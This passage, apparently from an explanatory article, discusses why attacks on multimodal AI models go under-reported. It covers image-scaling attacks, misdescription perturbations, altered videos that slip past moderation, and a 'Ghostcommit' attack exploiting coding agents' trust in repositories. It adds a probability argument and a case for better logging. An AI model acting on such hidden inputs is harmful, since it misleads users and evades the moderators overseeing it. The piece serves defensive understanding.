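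Victims will often have no reason to start such an investigation. In the image-scaling attack, the user sees an ordinary photograph. If the company's logs contain only the original upload, an investigator sees the same photograph and may blame the model for a strange mistake. A perturbation that makes a model misdescribe a scene leaves even less evidence, because multimodal models also misdescribe unaltered pictures.

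Moderation systems are also more likely to record failed attacks than successful ones. If someone alters a violent video and the model passes it, the system logs it as harmless. The platform learns of the mistake only if a user complains or a moderator happens to check the video.

The usual public databases of security flaws don't fill this gap. They assign a number, called a CVE, to a specific flaw in a specific product. Hyrax argues that Ghostcommit will never get one, because it exploits the way multimodal coding agents in general trust the contents of a repository. Even a complete database would not record how often criminals had used the flaws.

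A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are not happening. Suppose that each successful attack has a 5% chance of leading to a confirmed public report. After ten successful attacks, the chance of no report at all would still be

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If each attack had a 5% chance of being reported, the chance of seeing no reports after 100 attacks would be below 1%. The absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence against large campaigns than against a few careful attackers. The 5% is only an assumption, and nobody can estimate the real figure without better records. Companies could improve their records cheaply by storing the exact image the model received and the actions that followed.
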